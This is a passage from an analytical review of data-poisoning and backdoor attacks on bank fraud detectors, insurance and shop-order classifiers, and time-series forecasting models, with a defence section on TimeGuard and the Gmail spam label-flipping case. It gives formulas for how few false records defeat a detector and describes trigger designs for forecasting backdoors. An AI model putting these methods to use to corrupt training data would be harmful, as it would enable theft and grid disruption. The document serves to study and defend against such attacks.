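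Knowing the features and the update schedule did not consistently help the attacker. But an attacker with full knowledge was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

Paladini and colleagues attribute the largest losses to "shallower" models such as logistic regression and the support vector machine, but the table suggests another explanation. When the attacker knows nothing, detectors that flag a larger share of honest transfers have smaller losses in every case. The random forest may have done well mainly because it flagged more transfers. Six detectors are too few to separate the two explanations, and a fair comparison would first set all of them to the same false positive rate.

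The absolute sums are less certain than the ranking. Most of the frauds used to train the detectors were artificial, and the attacker trained the substitute on older data from the same bank. The researchers concede that real attackers would struggle to get such data.

### How much of the loss comes from retraining

An attacker who finds payments that the detector misses can steal money even if the bank never retrains it. Running the same attack against a detector that isn't retrained during the two months would show how much retraining adds to the losses. Paladini and colleagues did not do this, so nobody can tell how much of the losses they report came from evasion and how much from poisoning. Their results contain only indirect evidence on this question.

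Most of the money was probably stolen after the first update. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the weekly sum stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week on average. If it grew by a steady 80%, only about 2% of the eight-week total would be stolen in the first two weeks. The attack therefore depended on later, larger frauds getting through. But the attacker planned to increase the amounts and the number of transfers anyway, and a detector that was never updated might have missed many of these frauds too. The later frauds would also have looked less unusual because the customer's history contained earlier ones.

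Each catch ended the attack on that customer. In 34 of the 36 set-ups where the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the median catch came within 14 days of the start, before a detector updated every two weeks could train on poisoned records. So in these set-ups, detectors that had not yet learned from the attack made at least half of the catches.

Retraining twice as often generally made little difference to losses, which also suggests that evasion accounts for much of the loss. The neural network was an exception when the attacker had full knowledge. Its losses ranged from €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly updates and from €461,355 to €555,422 with updates every two weeks. Even this difference is not clear evidence of poisoning, because the attacker waited for each update before trying larger sums, so weekly updates probably allowed more rounds of increases.

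An attacker with full knowledge did not need retraining to get any single fraud past the detector, because they could test each one on an exact copy. Retraining may still have allowed larger amounts to pass later. The simulation shows that mislabelled frauds enter the training data and that patient attackers can steal a lot, but retraining may have contributed anything from a little to a substantial amount to those thefts.

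### A defence and what it costs honest customers

Paladini's team also tested a defence that trains the detector on imitation attacks. At each update, the bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes details that a thief could not easily copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. It leaves the amount and time unchanged because a careful thief would imitate those. The bank then keeps the altered transfers that a preliminary version of the detector fails to flag, labels them "fraud" and retrains the detector with them.

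The table shows how the defence changed the average loss.

| Detector | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with autoencoder | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |

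One failure doesn't show in these averages. When an attacker with no knowledge used the cautious strategy against the forest with the autoencoder, the loss rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction mistakenly presents this figure as the smallest reduction.

The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud on an account, which also keeps the false record out of the training data. It is less effective once a fraud has passed. In one set-up with the support vector machine, the weekly sum stolen then grew by an average of 256% a week, but the total loss was still 68% lower than without the defence. An attacker who knew everything, including the defence, still evaded the detectors in nearly all tests but found fewer frauds that would pass.

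Two established defences, removing unusual training records and training on slightly perturbed examples, did not consistently help. The frauds resembled normal payments too closely to stand out as unusual.

The defence also flagged more honest transfers by mistake, raising the number of false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. For a bank that handles 100,000 honest transfers a month and wrongly flags 5,000 of them, that would add roughly 670 to 4,100 false alarms a month. This is hard to avoid, because a normal amount sent to a new recipient over a new connection may be a theft or a customer paying a plumber from a new phone.

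The defence also has to start from an archive free of attacks. A bank that has already stored many frauds as legitimate would copy some of them as examples of honest behaviour.

### An insurance experiment with inconsistent results

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports much greater damage from a simple attack. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims, then trained a random forest on the altered data to detect fraud.

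| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The reported figures, which have a detector going from catching nearly nine in ten frauds to missing more than half of them after poisoning, cannot all be right. Recall, the false positive rate and the share of claims that are fraud determine both precision and accuracy. The clean model's precision of 79% implies that about 2% of claims are fraud, while its accuracy of 97.2% implies 20%. For the poisoned model, precision implies about 3.5% and accuracy implies about 45%. If 2% of claims were fraud, the poisoned model's accuracy would be about 96%, not the reported 74.5%.

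The paper also describes the attack inconsistently, in one passage as flipping 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels and in another as flipping 5% of the fraud labels. Flipping only fraud labels should have almost no effect. By the label-noise formula, it would multiply every fraud probability by 0.95, so at a threshold of 0.5 the decision would change only for claims with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.53.

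The first version could do more harm because fraud is rare, but it might also have spoiled the test. Kure and colleagues describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which would put the same errors in the test labels. If 5.7% of the claims are fraud and 5% of all labels are flipped, so many honest claims would be labeled as fraud in the test set that the clean model's measured recall would fall from 88% to 47% without any change to the model. This matches the reported figure, but the match may be a coincidence, and wrong test labels would not explain the drop in precision.

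The paper's abstract also says that defences restored 15% to 20% of accuracy on average, but the results section contains no test of a defence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much harm can result when 5% of labels are wrong.

### Earlier experiments with shop orders and card histories

An online shop's fraud detector is easier to poison than a bank's in one respect, because the shop's customers partly control the labels. A shop may label an order legitimate if the customer pays and fraudulent if they don't. Someone who pays late can therefore change a label from "fraud" to "legitimate". Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a 2021 experiment that tested what an attacker could achieve with such orders.

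The experimenters generated a small artificial dataset, trained two simple models on it, and computed the poisoned orders that would do the most damage. With 100 of these orders, a linear regression's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 56% (guessing would give 50%), and a support vector machine's fell from 95% to 81.5%. Making the models accept particular fraudulent orders took far fewer poisoned orders, 21 for the linear regression and 12 for the support vector machine.

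The experimenters attribute the difference between the models to flexibility. The support vector machine can bend its boundary around a few odd orders without changing the rest, so an attacker can more easily teach it an exception but will find it harder to ruin altogether. This agrees with the later finding that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning of small groups. The counts are a poor guide to what would happen at a shop with millions of orders, because the dataset was small and the attacker needed to know a good deal about the model and its data.

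Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) next planted backdoors in models trained on customers' card histories, in work that first appeared in 2023 (*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*). The histories were sequences of merchant category codes, which record the kind of shop a customer paid. The trigger was one or two rare codes at the end of the sequence. Cardholders can control these codes by choosing where to shop, but they can't control most of the columns used in the earlier attacks on tables.

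The models predicted whether customers would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to and whether they were married. None detected fraud, and their accuracy on clean data was poor, between 55% and 64%. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training sequences, a large share for a backdoor. In one version, they started from a clean model and changed only its internal representation of the two rare codes, so its behaviour on sequences without these codes did not change.

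On the marital-status data, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 82% to 86% of cases. The clean models would have given that label by mistake in about 37% of cases. On the other two tasks, the trigger's success rate ranged from 41% to 76%, so the backdoor often failed there.

A second version reached 95% or more on all three tasks. For this version, Ermilova and colleagues built a model with one output for clean sequences, another for sequences with the trigger, and a detector that chose between them. An attacker would have to supply the bank with the finished model, which is closer to tampering with the model than to poisoning its data. The study shows that a payment history can carry a trigger, but the method has not been tested on a good fraud detector.

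### Can fraudsters inject enough payments?

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that fraudsters could poison a large payment processor's fraud detector. Outsiders cannot edit the training set, and the processor handles so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working together would find it extremely hard to add enough of their own to affect the model. Each attempt also needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money and may soon be blocked.

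The objection is convincing for attacks on the model as a whole. A fraudster who wanted to alter 0.1% of an archive of 500 million payments would need 500,000 accepted frauds. But the fraudster only needs to change the scores of payments similar to the ones they plan to make. Suppose the archive contains N such payments, of which F are labelled "fraud", and the bank checks payments that score above t. If the model scores them separately from the rest, they pass once the fraudster has added n records falsely labelled "legitimate", where

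n > F/t − N

The formula does not include the size of the whole archive. In the earlier example, where N = 400, F = 21 and t = 0.05, it gives 20, so 21 false records are enough.

The objection still holds for some kinds of payment. By the same formula, the fraudster would need more than 3,600 false records if half of the 400 payments were fraud. So a low threshold protects clearly suspicious kinds of payment but leaves borderline ones exposed. A bank ten times as large might have ten times as many similar payments, which would raise the number of false records needed from 20 to 200. Common kinds of payment at a large bank are therefore hard to poison, while rare kinds may not be. The false records must also pass the current detector before they can influence the next one.

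Fewer payments might be enough because, as Lunghi and colleagues mention, retraining can give the newest data a disproportionate influence. With the weights that Paladini's team used, 400 payments spread evenly over the past year count as much as 173 new ones. In the example, 9 new false records would then have the effect of 21.

Paladini's simulation shows that an attack may involve very few records. The published rates imply that when the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the detectors accepted between 55 and 114 frauds per attack, or 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers. That was enough to steal large sums. This doesn't refute the objection, though, because the attacker might have stolen almost as much if these records had never changed the model.

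Poisoning is also difficult because fraudsters cannot see some of the features the detector uses, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop terminal. Investigators may also block a card days after the detector accepted a payment, so an attacker cannot be sure that an accepted fraud will stay labelled as legitimate in the data.

### What customer disputes correct

Paladini and colleagues assumed that only the detector could protect a victim. Real customers complain when money disappears, and the bank can then relabel the transactions as fraud before it retrains the detector, or at least before a later update.

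Suppose ten frauds a week pass the detector and are labelled legitimate. Victims report eight of them, on average six weeks after the payment, so about 8 × 6 = 48 wrong labels are awaiting correction at any time. The other two are never corrected, which adds 104 wrong labels over a year. The archive then contains about 48 + 104 = 152 wrong labels, compared with 520 if nobody complained. Disputes therefore slow the poisoning considerably but do not end it, and the frauds that customers overlook are probably the small ones an attacker would start with.

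The delay matters more than the total suggests, because the labels not yet corrected belong to the newest payments, which count most in a detector that gives more weight to recent data. A bank could leave the last six weeks of payments out of training, but its detector would then be slow to learn new kinds of fraud.

Complaints from victims would probably have cut the simulated losses sharply. If the stolen sum grows by 80% a week, the last four weeks of an eight-week attack account for about 91% of the total, so a complaint after one month would prevent most of the loss on that account. Investigators could also find earlier frauds on the same account and correct several labels at once. The losses that Paladini and colleagues report are therefore better read as what an attacker could steal if no victim noticed.

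### When the detector blocks honest customers

Poisoning can also make a detector flag too many genuine transactions as fraud. Lunghi and colleagues describe attacks that use these false positives to block legitimate users from a service. Paladini's team did not simulate such attacks.

Suppose a bank's archive holds 400 payments to a small shop, 4 of them labelled "fraud", and the bank again checks anything that scores above 0.05. If 17 new payments to the shop are added and wrongly labelled "fraud", for example because customers dispute purchases they really made, the share rises to 21/417, just above the threshold. The bank then checks every customer of that shop. If it automatically declines payments above the threshold, the shop loses sales.

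With a low threshold, this takes far fewer records than getting frauds accepted. At first, 1% of the shop's payments were fraud, four points below the threshold. A group of 400 payments with 9% fraud is four points above it, but a fraudster would need more than 320 false records to bring that group below the threshold. False disputes are harder to produce in secret, however, because each one involves an identifiable account and may prompt an investigation, while a fraud that passes attracts no attention.

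Whether the error lasts also depends on how the bank investigates flagged payments. If it asks the customer about each one, it will find that most are honest and can label them correctly, which lowers the shop's fraud score again. If it declines the payments and records them as fraud without asking, each refusal becomes further evidence against the shop, and the next model will give the shop a fraud score at least as high. More false alarms make such unchecked refusals more likely, because investigators have less time for each case.

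Honest customers can suffer even without an attack. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat may give up accuracy for robustness to attacks, and so block more legitimate payments or miss more ordinary fraud.

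## What happens when a forecasting model is poisoned?

A forecasting model learns to predict later readings in a series from earlier ones. The later readings serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data, whereas a bank training a fraud detector needs someone to decide which past payments were fraud. Anyone who can change the recorded readings can therefore change both the forecasting model's inputs and the answers it learns from.

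### What differs from classification

A forecast usually has no threshold, so every shift in it reaches the user, whereas a shift in a classifier's score matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. If a shop orders as many units as its model predicts, a forecast that is 27 units too high leaves 27 units unsold. Many models predict a series of values, such as demand in each of the next 12 hours, so an attacker can choose the timing and shape of the error as well as its size.

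Developers cut the training examples out of one long series with a sliding window. Suppose a model predicts the next 12 readings from the last 12. The first training example has readings 1 to 12 as its features and readings 13 to 24 as its answer, and the second has readings 2 to 13 and 14 to 25. Away from the ends of the series, each reading belongs to the features of 12 examples and the answers of 12 others, so changing one reading alters 24 examples. For a model that predicts 720 readings from 96, the same change alters 816.

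Label flipping has no exact counterpart in forecasting, because the training windows overlap and a false answer in one window becomes a false input in a later one. Many windows also contain only part of an altered stretch, which makes it harder to separate clean examples from poisoned ones.

### How one reading creates a false trend

Suppose a shop sells 100 units on each of ten days and fits a straight line to these figures by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps to the readings. The line is flat, and the forecast for day 20 is 100. Now someone changes the figure for day 10 to 130. The slope of the line is

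slope = sum of (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / sum of (t − t̄)²

where t is the day, y the sales on that day, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. The average day is 5.5, and the bottom of the fraction is 82.5. The false reading lies 4.5 days after the average day, so it adds 4.5 × 30 = 135 to the top. The slope becomes 135/82.5, or about 1.64 units a day. Average sales rise to 103, and the forecast for day 20 becomes 103 + 14.5 × 1.64, or about 127. The forecast for day 30 would be 143, although real demand never moved.

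The same change on day 5 has almost no effect on the forecast. Day 5 is half a day before the average day, so the slope becomes −0.18 and the forecast for day 20 is 100.4.

Statisticians call a reading's power to pull the fitted line towards itself its leverage. For a straight line through n readings, it is

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / sum of (t − t̄)²

If a reading rises by 30, the line at that day rises by 30 times the leverage. The effect on a forecast for a later day T follows from a similar formula:

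effect per unit changed = 1/n + (t − t̄)(T − t̄) / sum of (t − t̄)²

For day 10 and a forecast for day 20, this is 0.89, so nearly nine tenths of the false increase passes into the forecast.

| Day changed to 130 | Leverage | Slope per day | Forecast for day 20 | Gap between the false reading and the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −1.64 | 79.3 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.18 | 100.4 | 26.9 |
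| 8 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 116.2 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.64 | 126.7 | 19.6 |

The last column shows why the harmful change is harder to detect. A high-leverage reading pulls the line towards itself, so it ends up closer to the line. A defender who looks for the worst-fitting reading would therefore suspect the harmless change on day 5 more than the harmful one on day 10. Trimmed regression has the same problem because it leaves out the worst-fitting readings.

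An attacker can also spread the change out. Lowering the first four readings and raising the last six by about 6 units each produces the same forecast of 127. None of these changes would stand out in a shop whose sales normally vary by ten units from day to day.

A single false reading has less effect when the history is longer. With 100 days of data, changing the last day to 130 raises the forecast ten days ahead by only 1.4 units. But demand changes, so many forecasters rely mainly on recent data. If the shop refits its line every day to the last ten days, the false reading first raises the ten-day forecast by 27 units, then by less each day. From the seventh day on, it lowers the forecast, by as much as 21 units on the last day it is included.

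### Tampering with the input of a fixed model

In the example, the false reading changes the model itself. An attacker can also leave the model alone and falsify the latest readings it works from. An autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values, shows the difference. The simplest version is

tomorrow = c + φ × today

With c = 50 and φ = 0.5, forecasts settle at 100. If an attacker changes today's reading from 100 to 130, the forecasts for the next three days are 115, 107.5 and 103.75, and the error fades. If poisoned training data instead raises c to 55, the long-run forecast is 110 whatever today's reading is, and it stays there until someone retrains the model on better data.

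*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) is an early formal treatment of attacks on forecasting models. The attacker makes limited changes to the inputs of a fixed linear model to pull its forecasts towards a chosen series. Despite the paper's title, the attacker does not change the training data, so the attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning under NIST's definitions. In practice, one false reading can both distort the current forecast and poison the model, because new inputs normally join the training data at the next update.

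### Backdoors in short forecasts

A false trend distorts every forecast, so users may notice it. A backdoor, as with the payment code, causes errors only when the input contains a trigger. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *BACKTIME* that they were the first to plant a backdoor in a model that forecasts several linked series at once.

1. The attacker trains a model on the clean series and finds the moments it predicts worst. Tests on traffic data showed that these are the easiest to exploit. The reason is probably the same as for the payments that looked like fraud, where the model had a large error left to remove.
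2. At each chosen moment, the attacker overwrites the four readings before it with a trigger and the seven after it with a chosen path, such as a rise followed by a fall.
3. A separate neural network designs each trigger from the readings just before it and from the links between the series. The trigger values stay within 0.2 standard deviations of the last untouched reading, and the path within 0.4.
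4. The victim trains on the altered series. Later, the attacker writes a trigger into the latest four readings, and the model predicts the chosen path.

Only one training window has the trigger at the end of its input and the whole path in its answer. In each of the next six windows, one more step of the path has moved from the answer into the input. Lin and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of each successive window when they optimise the trigger, from 7/7 for the first to 1/7 for the last.

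They tested the attack on three sets of traffic counts from Californian motorways, on weather records, and on readings from an electricity transformer (ETTm1). The models predicted the next 12 time steps from the previous 12, and the attacker poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series. The table shows averages over three forecasting models for a path that rises to a peak and falls back. It gives mean absolute errors, which are the average size of the gap between two series.

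| Data | Error on clean inputs, clean model | Error on clean inputs, poisoned model | Distance from attacker's path, clean model | Distance from attacker's path, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
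| Transformer (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

Poisoning cut the distance between the forecasts and the attacker's path by 44% to 84%. On the traffic data, the poisoned models followed the attacker's path about as closely as they normally follow real traffic, so the attacker controls the general course of the forecast but not its exact values.

The designed triggers did not always work better than random ones. On PEMS04, the FEDformer model's forecasts came within 16.67 of the path when the attacker reused one random trigger, but only within 25.92 with the designed triggers. A crude trigger can be enough, as it was with XGBoost on tabular data.

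The 3% figure understates how much data the attacker changes, because it counts moments of attack, and each one overwrites 11 readings. If none of these stretches overlapped, the attacker would alter a third of the readings in the affected series, or about 10% of the whole dataset. The attack was still effective on PEMS03 when the rate was halved from 3% to 1.5%.

### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

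A forecast of next month's electricity load needs hundreds of time steps, and a short trigger has less influence on distant ones. The poison also makes up a tiny part of what the model learns from. Suppose a model forecasts seven series 96 steps ahead, and an attacker poisons 10% of the windows but changes only 52 steps of one series in each. The false values then make up 0.1 × 1/7 × 52/96, or about 0.8%, of the values the model is trained to predict.

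*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) overcomes both problems by giving the attacker control of training. In its scenario, a company sends its data to a malicious outside training service. The attacker can then add a separate term for the backdoor to the loss and raise that term's weight, however rare the poisoned windows are. The attacker also puts the trigger into the series that most influence the target, at the time lag where each correlates most closely with the target. The attacker poisons a mixture of windows. Some already resemble the chosen path, which makes the link between trigger and path easy to learn, while others contradict it, so the model can predict the path only from the trigger.

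They tested the attack on seven datasets and six forecasting models, with 10% of the training windows poisoned, and report that poisoning 1% can be enough. Across all 42 combinations, the average distance from the attacker's path was 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BackTime, and the error on clean inputs rose by 0.7%. (The distances are on a different scale from the traffic counts.) The next table shows the results on one set of transformer readings as the forecasts grew longer.

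| Steps predicted | Clean-input error, clean model | Clean-input error, BadTime | Distance from path, clean model | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.464 | 0.459 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

BackTime hardly changed these forecasts at any length. BadTime still worked at 720 steps, although its path covered only the first 55% of the forecast and the distance includes ordinary error on the remaining 45%. Because the attacker reweighted the loss, the result does not show that someone who could only alter the data would succeed over such long horizons. Like the two-output model that Ermilova and colleagues built for card histories, BadTime requires the attacker to supply the finished model.

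Xiang and colleagues also give reason to doubt how well hidden the earlier attack, BackTime, is. Lin and colleagues had found that two anomaly detectors, programs that look for unusual readings, did little better than chance on their poisoned data, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.65. Xiang and colleagues found that the same detectors separated BackTime's data from clean data with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.80 on three sets of transformer readings.

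In both attacks, the false path begins as soon as the forecast does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, wanted to delay it by an amount they could choose separately for each series. For example, an attacker might want a false traffic jam to appear first on the side roads and later on the main road. Their trigger generator takes the intended position of the path as an extra input, so the shape of the trigger encodes when the path should start. They again altered 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series and tested the same three forecasting models as in BackTime. The table gives the results for one of their two trigger designs.

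| Data | Clean-input error, BackTime | Clean-input error, delayed attack | Distance from path, BackTime | Distance from path, delayed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10.69 | 10.81 | 23.22 | 3.68 |
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.53 | 18.32 | 22.04 | 17.21 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 22.28 | 21.88 | 30.75 | 27.85 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 18.99 | 18.32 | 25.10 | 17.52 |
| Transformer (ETTh1) | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.74 | 2.90 |

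The gain is large on the weather data and moderate on traffic, but the other design did better on the transformer data (2.22). The comparison also favours the new method, because the test placed the path at a random position in each series and BackTime's triggers contain no information about position. The clean-input errors for PEMS03 and PEMS08 are the same to two decimal places, which may be a copying mistake.

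The delays in the experiment were much shorter than those in the scenarios that motivated it. Liu and colleagues describe traffic jams two and a half hours later and share prices several days later. But their models predicted 12 steps and the path took up seven, so the path could start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes for traffic counts taken every five minutes.

### When a small forecast error does great damage

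All three studies measure an attack's success by how closely the forecast follows the path the attacker chose. But the harm to the victim depends on the decisions made from the forecast, and a small error can do more harm than a large one if it comes when an important decision depends on the forecast.

Suppose a network operator must cover any shortfall in solar power at short notice. Each missing megawatt-hour costs an extra €5 at midday, when spare capacity is plentiful, and an extra €200 in the evening. A forecast that is 5 megawatt-hours too high in each of four midday hours has a total error of 20 megawatt-hours and costs an extra €100. A forecast that is 5 megawatt-hours too high in a single evening hour has a quarter of that error but costs an extra €1,000. The direction of the error also matters, since an evening forecast that was 5 megawatt-hours too low would leave the operator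 with unneeded reserves instead of a shortage.

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, an attack based on this principle for local electricity networks. GridTroj simulates the operator's decisions to find the part of the day when a wrong forecast does the most harm. It then takes real stretches of past data that would have been costly if forecast at that time, and alters them to raise the cost further while keeping them physically plausible, for example with no solar power at night.

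The researchers simulated networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points and forecast the next day in 15-minute steps. A program used the forecast to plan the day, and the researchers then applied the plan to what really happened. The cost gap is the relative difference between this result and that of the best plan possible with a perfect forecast, so 0.20 means 20% worse. The table shows averages over the four networks.

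| Task | Measure | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Cost gap | 0.110 | 0.462 | 0.599 | 0.873 |
| Voltage control | Limit violations | 0.12% | 0.43% | 0.58% | 0.80% |
| Choosing the cheapest supply | Cost gap | 0.013 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| Choosing the cheapest supply | Limit violations | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric cars | Cost gap | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.199 | 0.278 |
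| Both, with electric cars | Limit violations | 0.14% | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.48% |

For voltage control, the "cost" consists of lost power and penalties for bad voltages. GridTroj did the most harm in every task, and Chen and colleagues show a case in which it did more damage than BackTime with a smaller deviation in the forecast. Removing the part of GridTroj that chooses the target reduced the gap for voltage control from 0.873 to 0.522. On clean inputs, the poisoned model's mean absolute error was only 4% to 16% higher than an unpoisoned model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack.

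In one simulated day, the poisoned model predicted too much solar power. The operator therefore did not charge the batteries enough, bought power at peak prices and cut back the charging of electric cars. The voltage equipment's settings did not change, because the false forecast did not affect which settings were best. The damage was mainly financial, and limit violations stayed below 1% on average. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not slow car charging, the planning program found no solution that met all the limits. This suggests a security problem but does not show that a real network would fail, since operators have emergency measures outside the program.

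The study's published procedure trains the forecasting model and the trigger generator together, so the results best fit an attacker who supplies the model or can imitate it well. This differs from the attacker the study describes, an outsider who does not know how the victim's model works. The attacker also needs a good simulation of the operator's decisions.

### A defence that trains on trusted pieces

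Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting in *TIMEGUARD* and found that none worked well. They give two reasons. Many of these defences evaluate a whole window at once, so if only 30% of the series contain poison, the clean ones largely determine the result. Others look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, but in forecasting, the losses on clean and poisoned windows became almost equal within the first few passes through the data, so learning speed no longer distinguished them.

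Their own defence, TimeGuard, judges each series in each window separately and trains only on the pieces it trusts.

1. It trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker taught the data a link from trigger to path, not from path to trigger, so poisoned pieces should be harder to reconstruct.
2. It measures how closely each piece resembles its nearest neighbours. Poisoned pieces share a similar trigger and path and therefore look unusually alike.
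3. It starts training on the pieces that pass both tests. It then gradually admits others, up to half of the data, choosing those that the model predicts well from among the ones that look least alike.

A larger distance from the attacker's path means a better defence. The table shows results against BackTime, averaged over three forecasting models. PDB was the strongest of the older defences on the traffic data but, unlike TimeGuard, it needs a set of examples known to be clean.

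| Data | Clean-input error, no defence | Clean-input error, TimeGuard | Distance from path, no defence | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.61 | 18.05 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 39.30 |
| Weather | 10.77 | 10.72 | 15.91 | 56.44 | 66.53 |
| Transformer (ETTm1) | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

The improvement is clear on the traffic data. On the transformer data, TimeGuard barely beat PDB, and the error on clean inputs rose by 14%, well above the 5% stated in the paper's summary. Training on the traffic data took 58% longer with TimeGuard than without a defence.

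A large distance between the forecast and the attacker's path shows that the attack missed its target, but the forecast may still be wrong. A model that responded to the trigger with nonsense would score very well on this measure, even though an electricity operator could not use its forecasts.

The neighbour test also depends on poisoned pieces looking alike. Nguyen and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified model. The proof puts an upper limit on how far the forecast can stray from the attacker's path, and the limit is tighter when the poisoned inputs lie close together. But it doesn't rule out a successful attack with more varied examples, because a looser limit doesn't mean that the attack fails.

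TimeGuard works during training, so it cannot help a company whose training service is the attacker. That company can instead retrain the delivered model on its own clean data. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, retraining with half of the training data removed 86% to 95% of BadTime's effect, but retraining with 5% removed only 18% to 52%. These methods also do not detect a trigger as it arrives. Nguyen's team tested three detectors for this purpose, and the best had an average AUC of only 0.55.

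### Could an attacker write to the series twice?

Like any backdoor, one in a forecasting model requires access twice, first to the training series and later to the live readings.

The traffic experiment uses PEMS03, which contains 358 series from road detectors and has about 55 days of training data. An attacker who alters 30% of the series at 3% of the time steps has to falsify readings from 107 detectors about nine times a day for the whole period. Nobody could plausibly do this by driving cars over the detectors. BackTime also picks the moments that a clean model predicts worst, which the attacker can identify only after the traffic has been recorded. The attack therefore suits someone who can edit the stored archive, such as an employee, an intruder or the publisher of a tampered copy of a public dataset.

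Writing the trigger later is even harder because the attacker has to do it live, using only earlier data to design the trigger before the readings arrive. The trigger also changes values by no more than 0.2 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might produce it physically by controlling the traffic at a junction, but ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide such a small signal. Falsifying the data on its way to the model is more realistic. Xiang and colleagues list tampered sensors or smart meters and a compromised data feed as possible ways to do this. Their trigger changes only 28 values in two series.

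Someone who can falsify live readings may not need a backdoor, since false inputs can also mislead a clean model, but a backdoor gives the attacker more control. In the electricity simulations, GridTroj caused a cost gap of 0.873 for voltage control, compared with 0.289 for an attack that only altered a clean model's inputs. Part of that difference may be due to the forecasting models, because Chen and colleagues ran the input attack on an older type of model.

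Simple false trends are much easier to create. Suppose a wholesaler refits its demand forecast every Sunday night, and a customer places large orders on Sundays and cancels them on Mondays. If the wholesaler does not remove cancelled orders from its data, the last and most influential reading is false every week. The customer needs no trigger or access to any computer system. The wholesaler can easily stop the attack by training only on completed sales.

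The BadTime experiments included one financial dataset, a set of exchange rates. Averaged over the six models, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen path was 0.55 for clean models, 0.20 for models poisoned with BadTime and 0.51 for those poisoned with BackTime. So an attacker who controls the training can use BadTime to steer an exchange-rate forecast toward that path. The test did not include trading decisions, so it is unclear whether anyone could profit from this. Exchange rates are also public, and a false history would disagree with every other source. A firm that relies on a single data supplier without checking it would be more exposed than one that compares several.

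An attacker might not need access to the victim's own archive if the victim uses a pretrained forecasting model, which learns from a large collection of series before a user applies it to a new one. Users normally can't inspect the whole collection. Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard on a forecaster built on a language model. It increased the distance between the forecasts and the attacker's path at least fivefold and changed the error on clean inputs by 3.8%. But their threat model assumes that the attacker has poisoned the series on which the defender trains, so their test did not measure how many altered series in a pretraining collection would be enough to plant a backdoor. The experiments on language models by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share, but the figure of 250 documents may not carry over to numerical series.

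## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers who poison a model in a laboratory know what they changed, and they usually have a clean model for comparison. Outside the laboratory, investigators have to show that someone altered data on purpose, that the data reached a training set, that the model changed as a result, and that the change harmed somebody. In the best-documented public cases, they have shown only some of these things.

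### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or not spam. Google's Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's decision boundary. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

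This is label flipping by outsiders. The spammers had more power than the attacker in Nelson and colleagues' SpamBayes experiment, because that attacker could write messages but not choose their labels. The case counts as a confirmed attempt on a deployed model because the company that runs the filter observed the false reports. But Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter or let more spam through, so there is no record of an effect on the model or harm to users.

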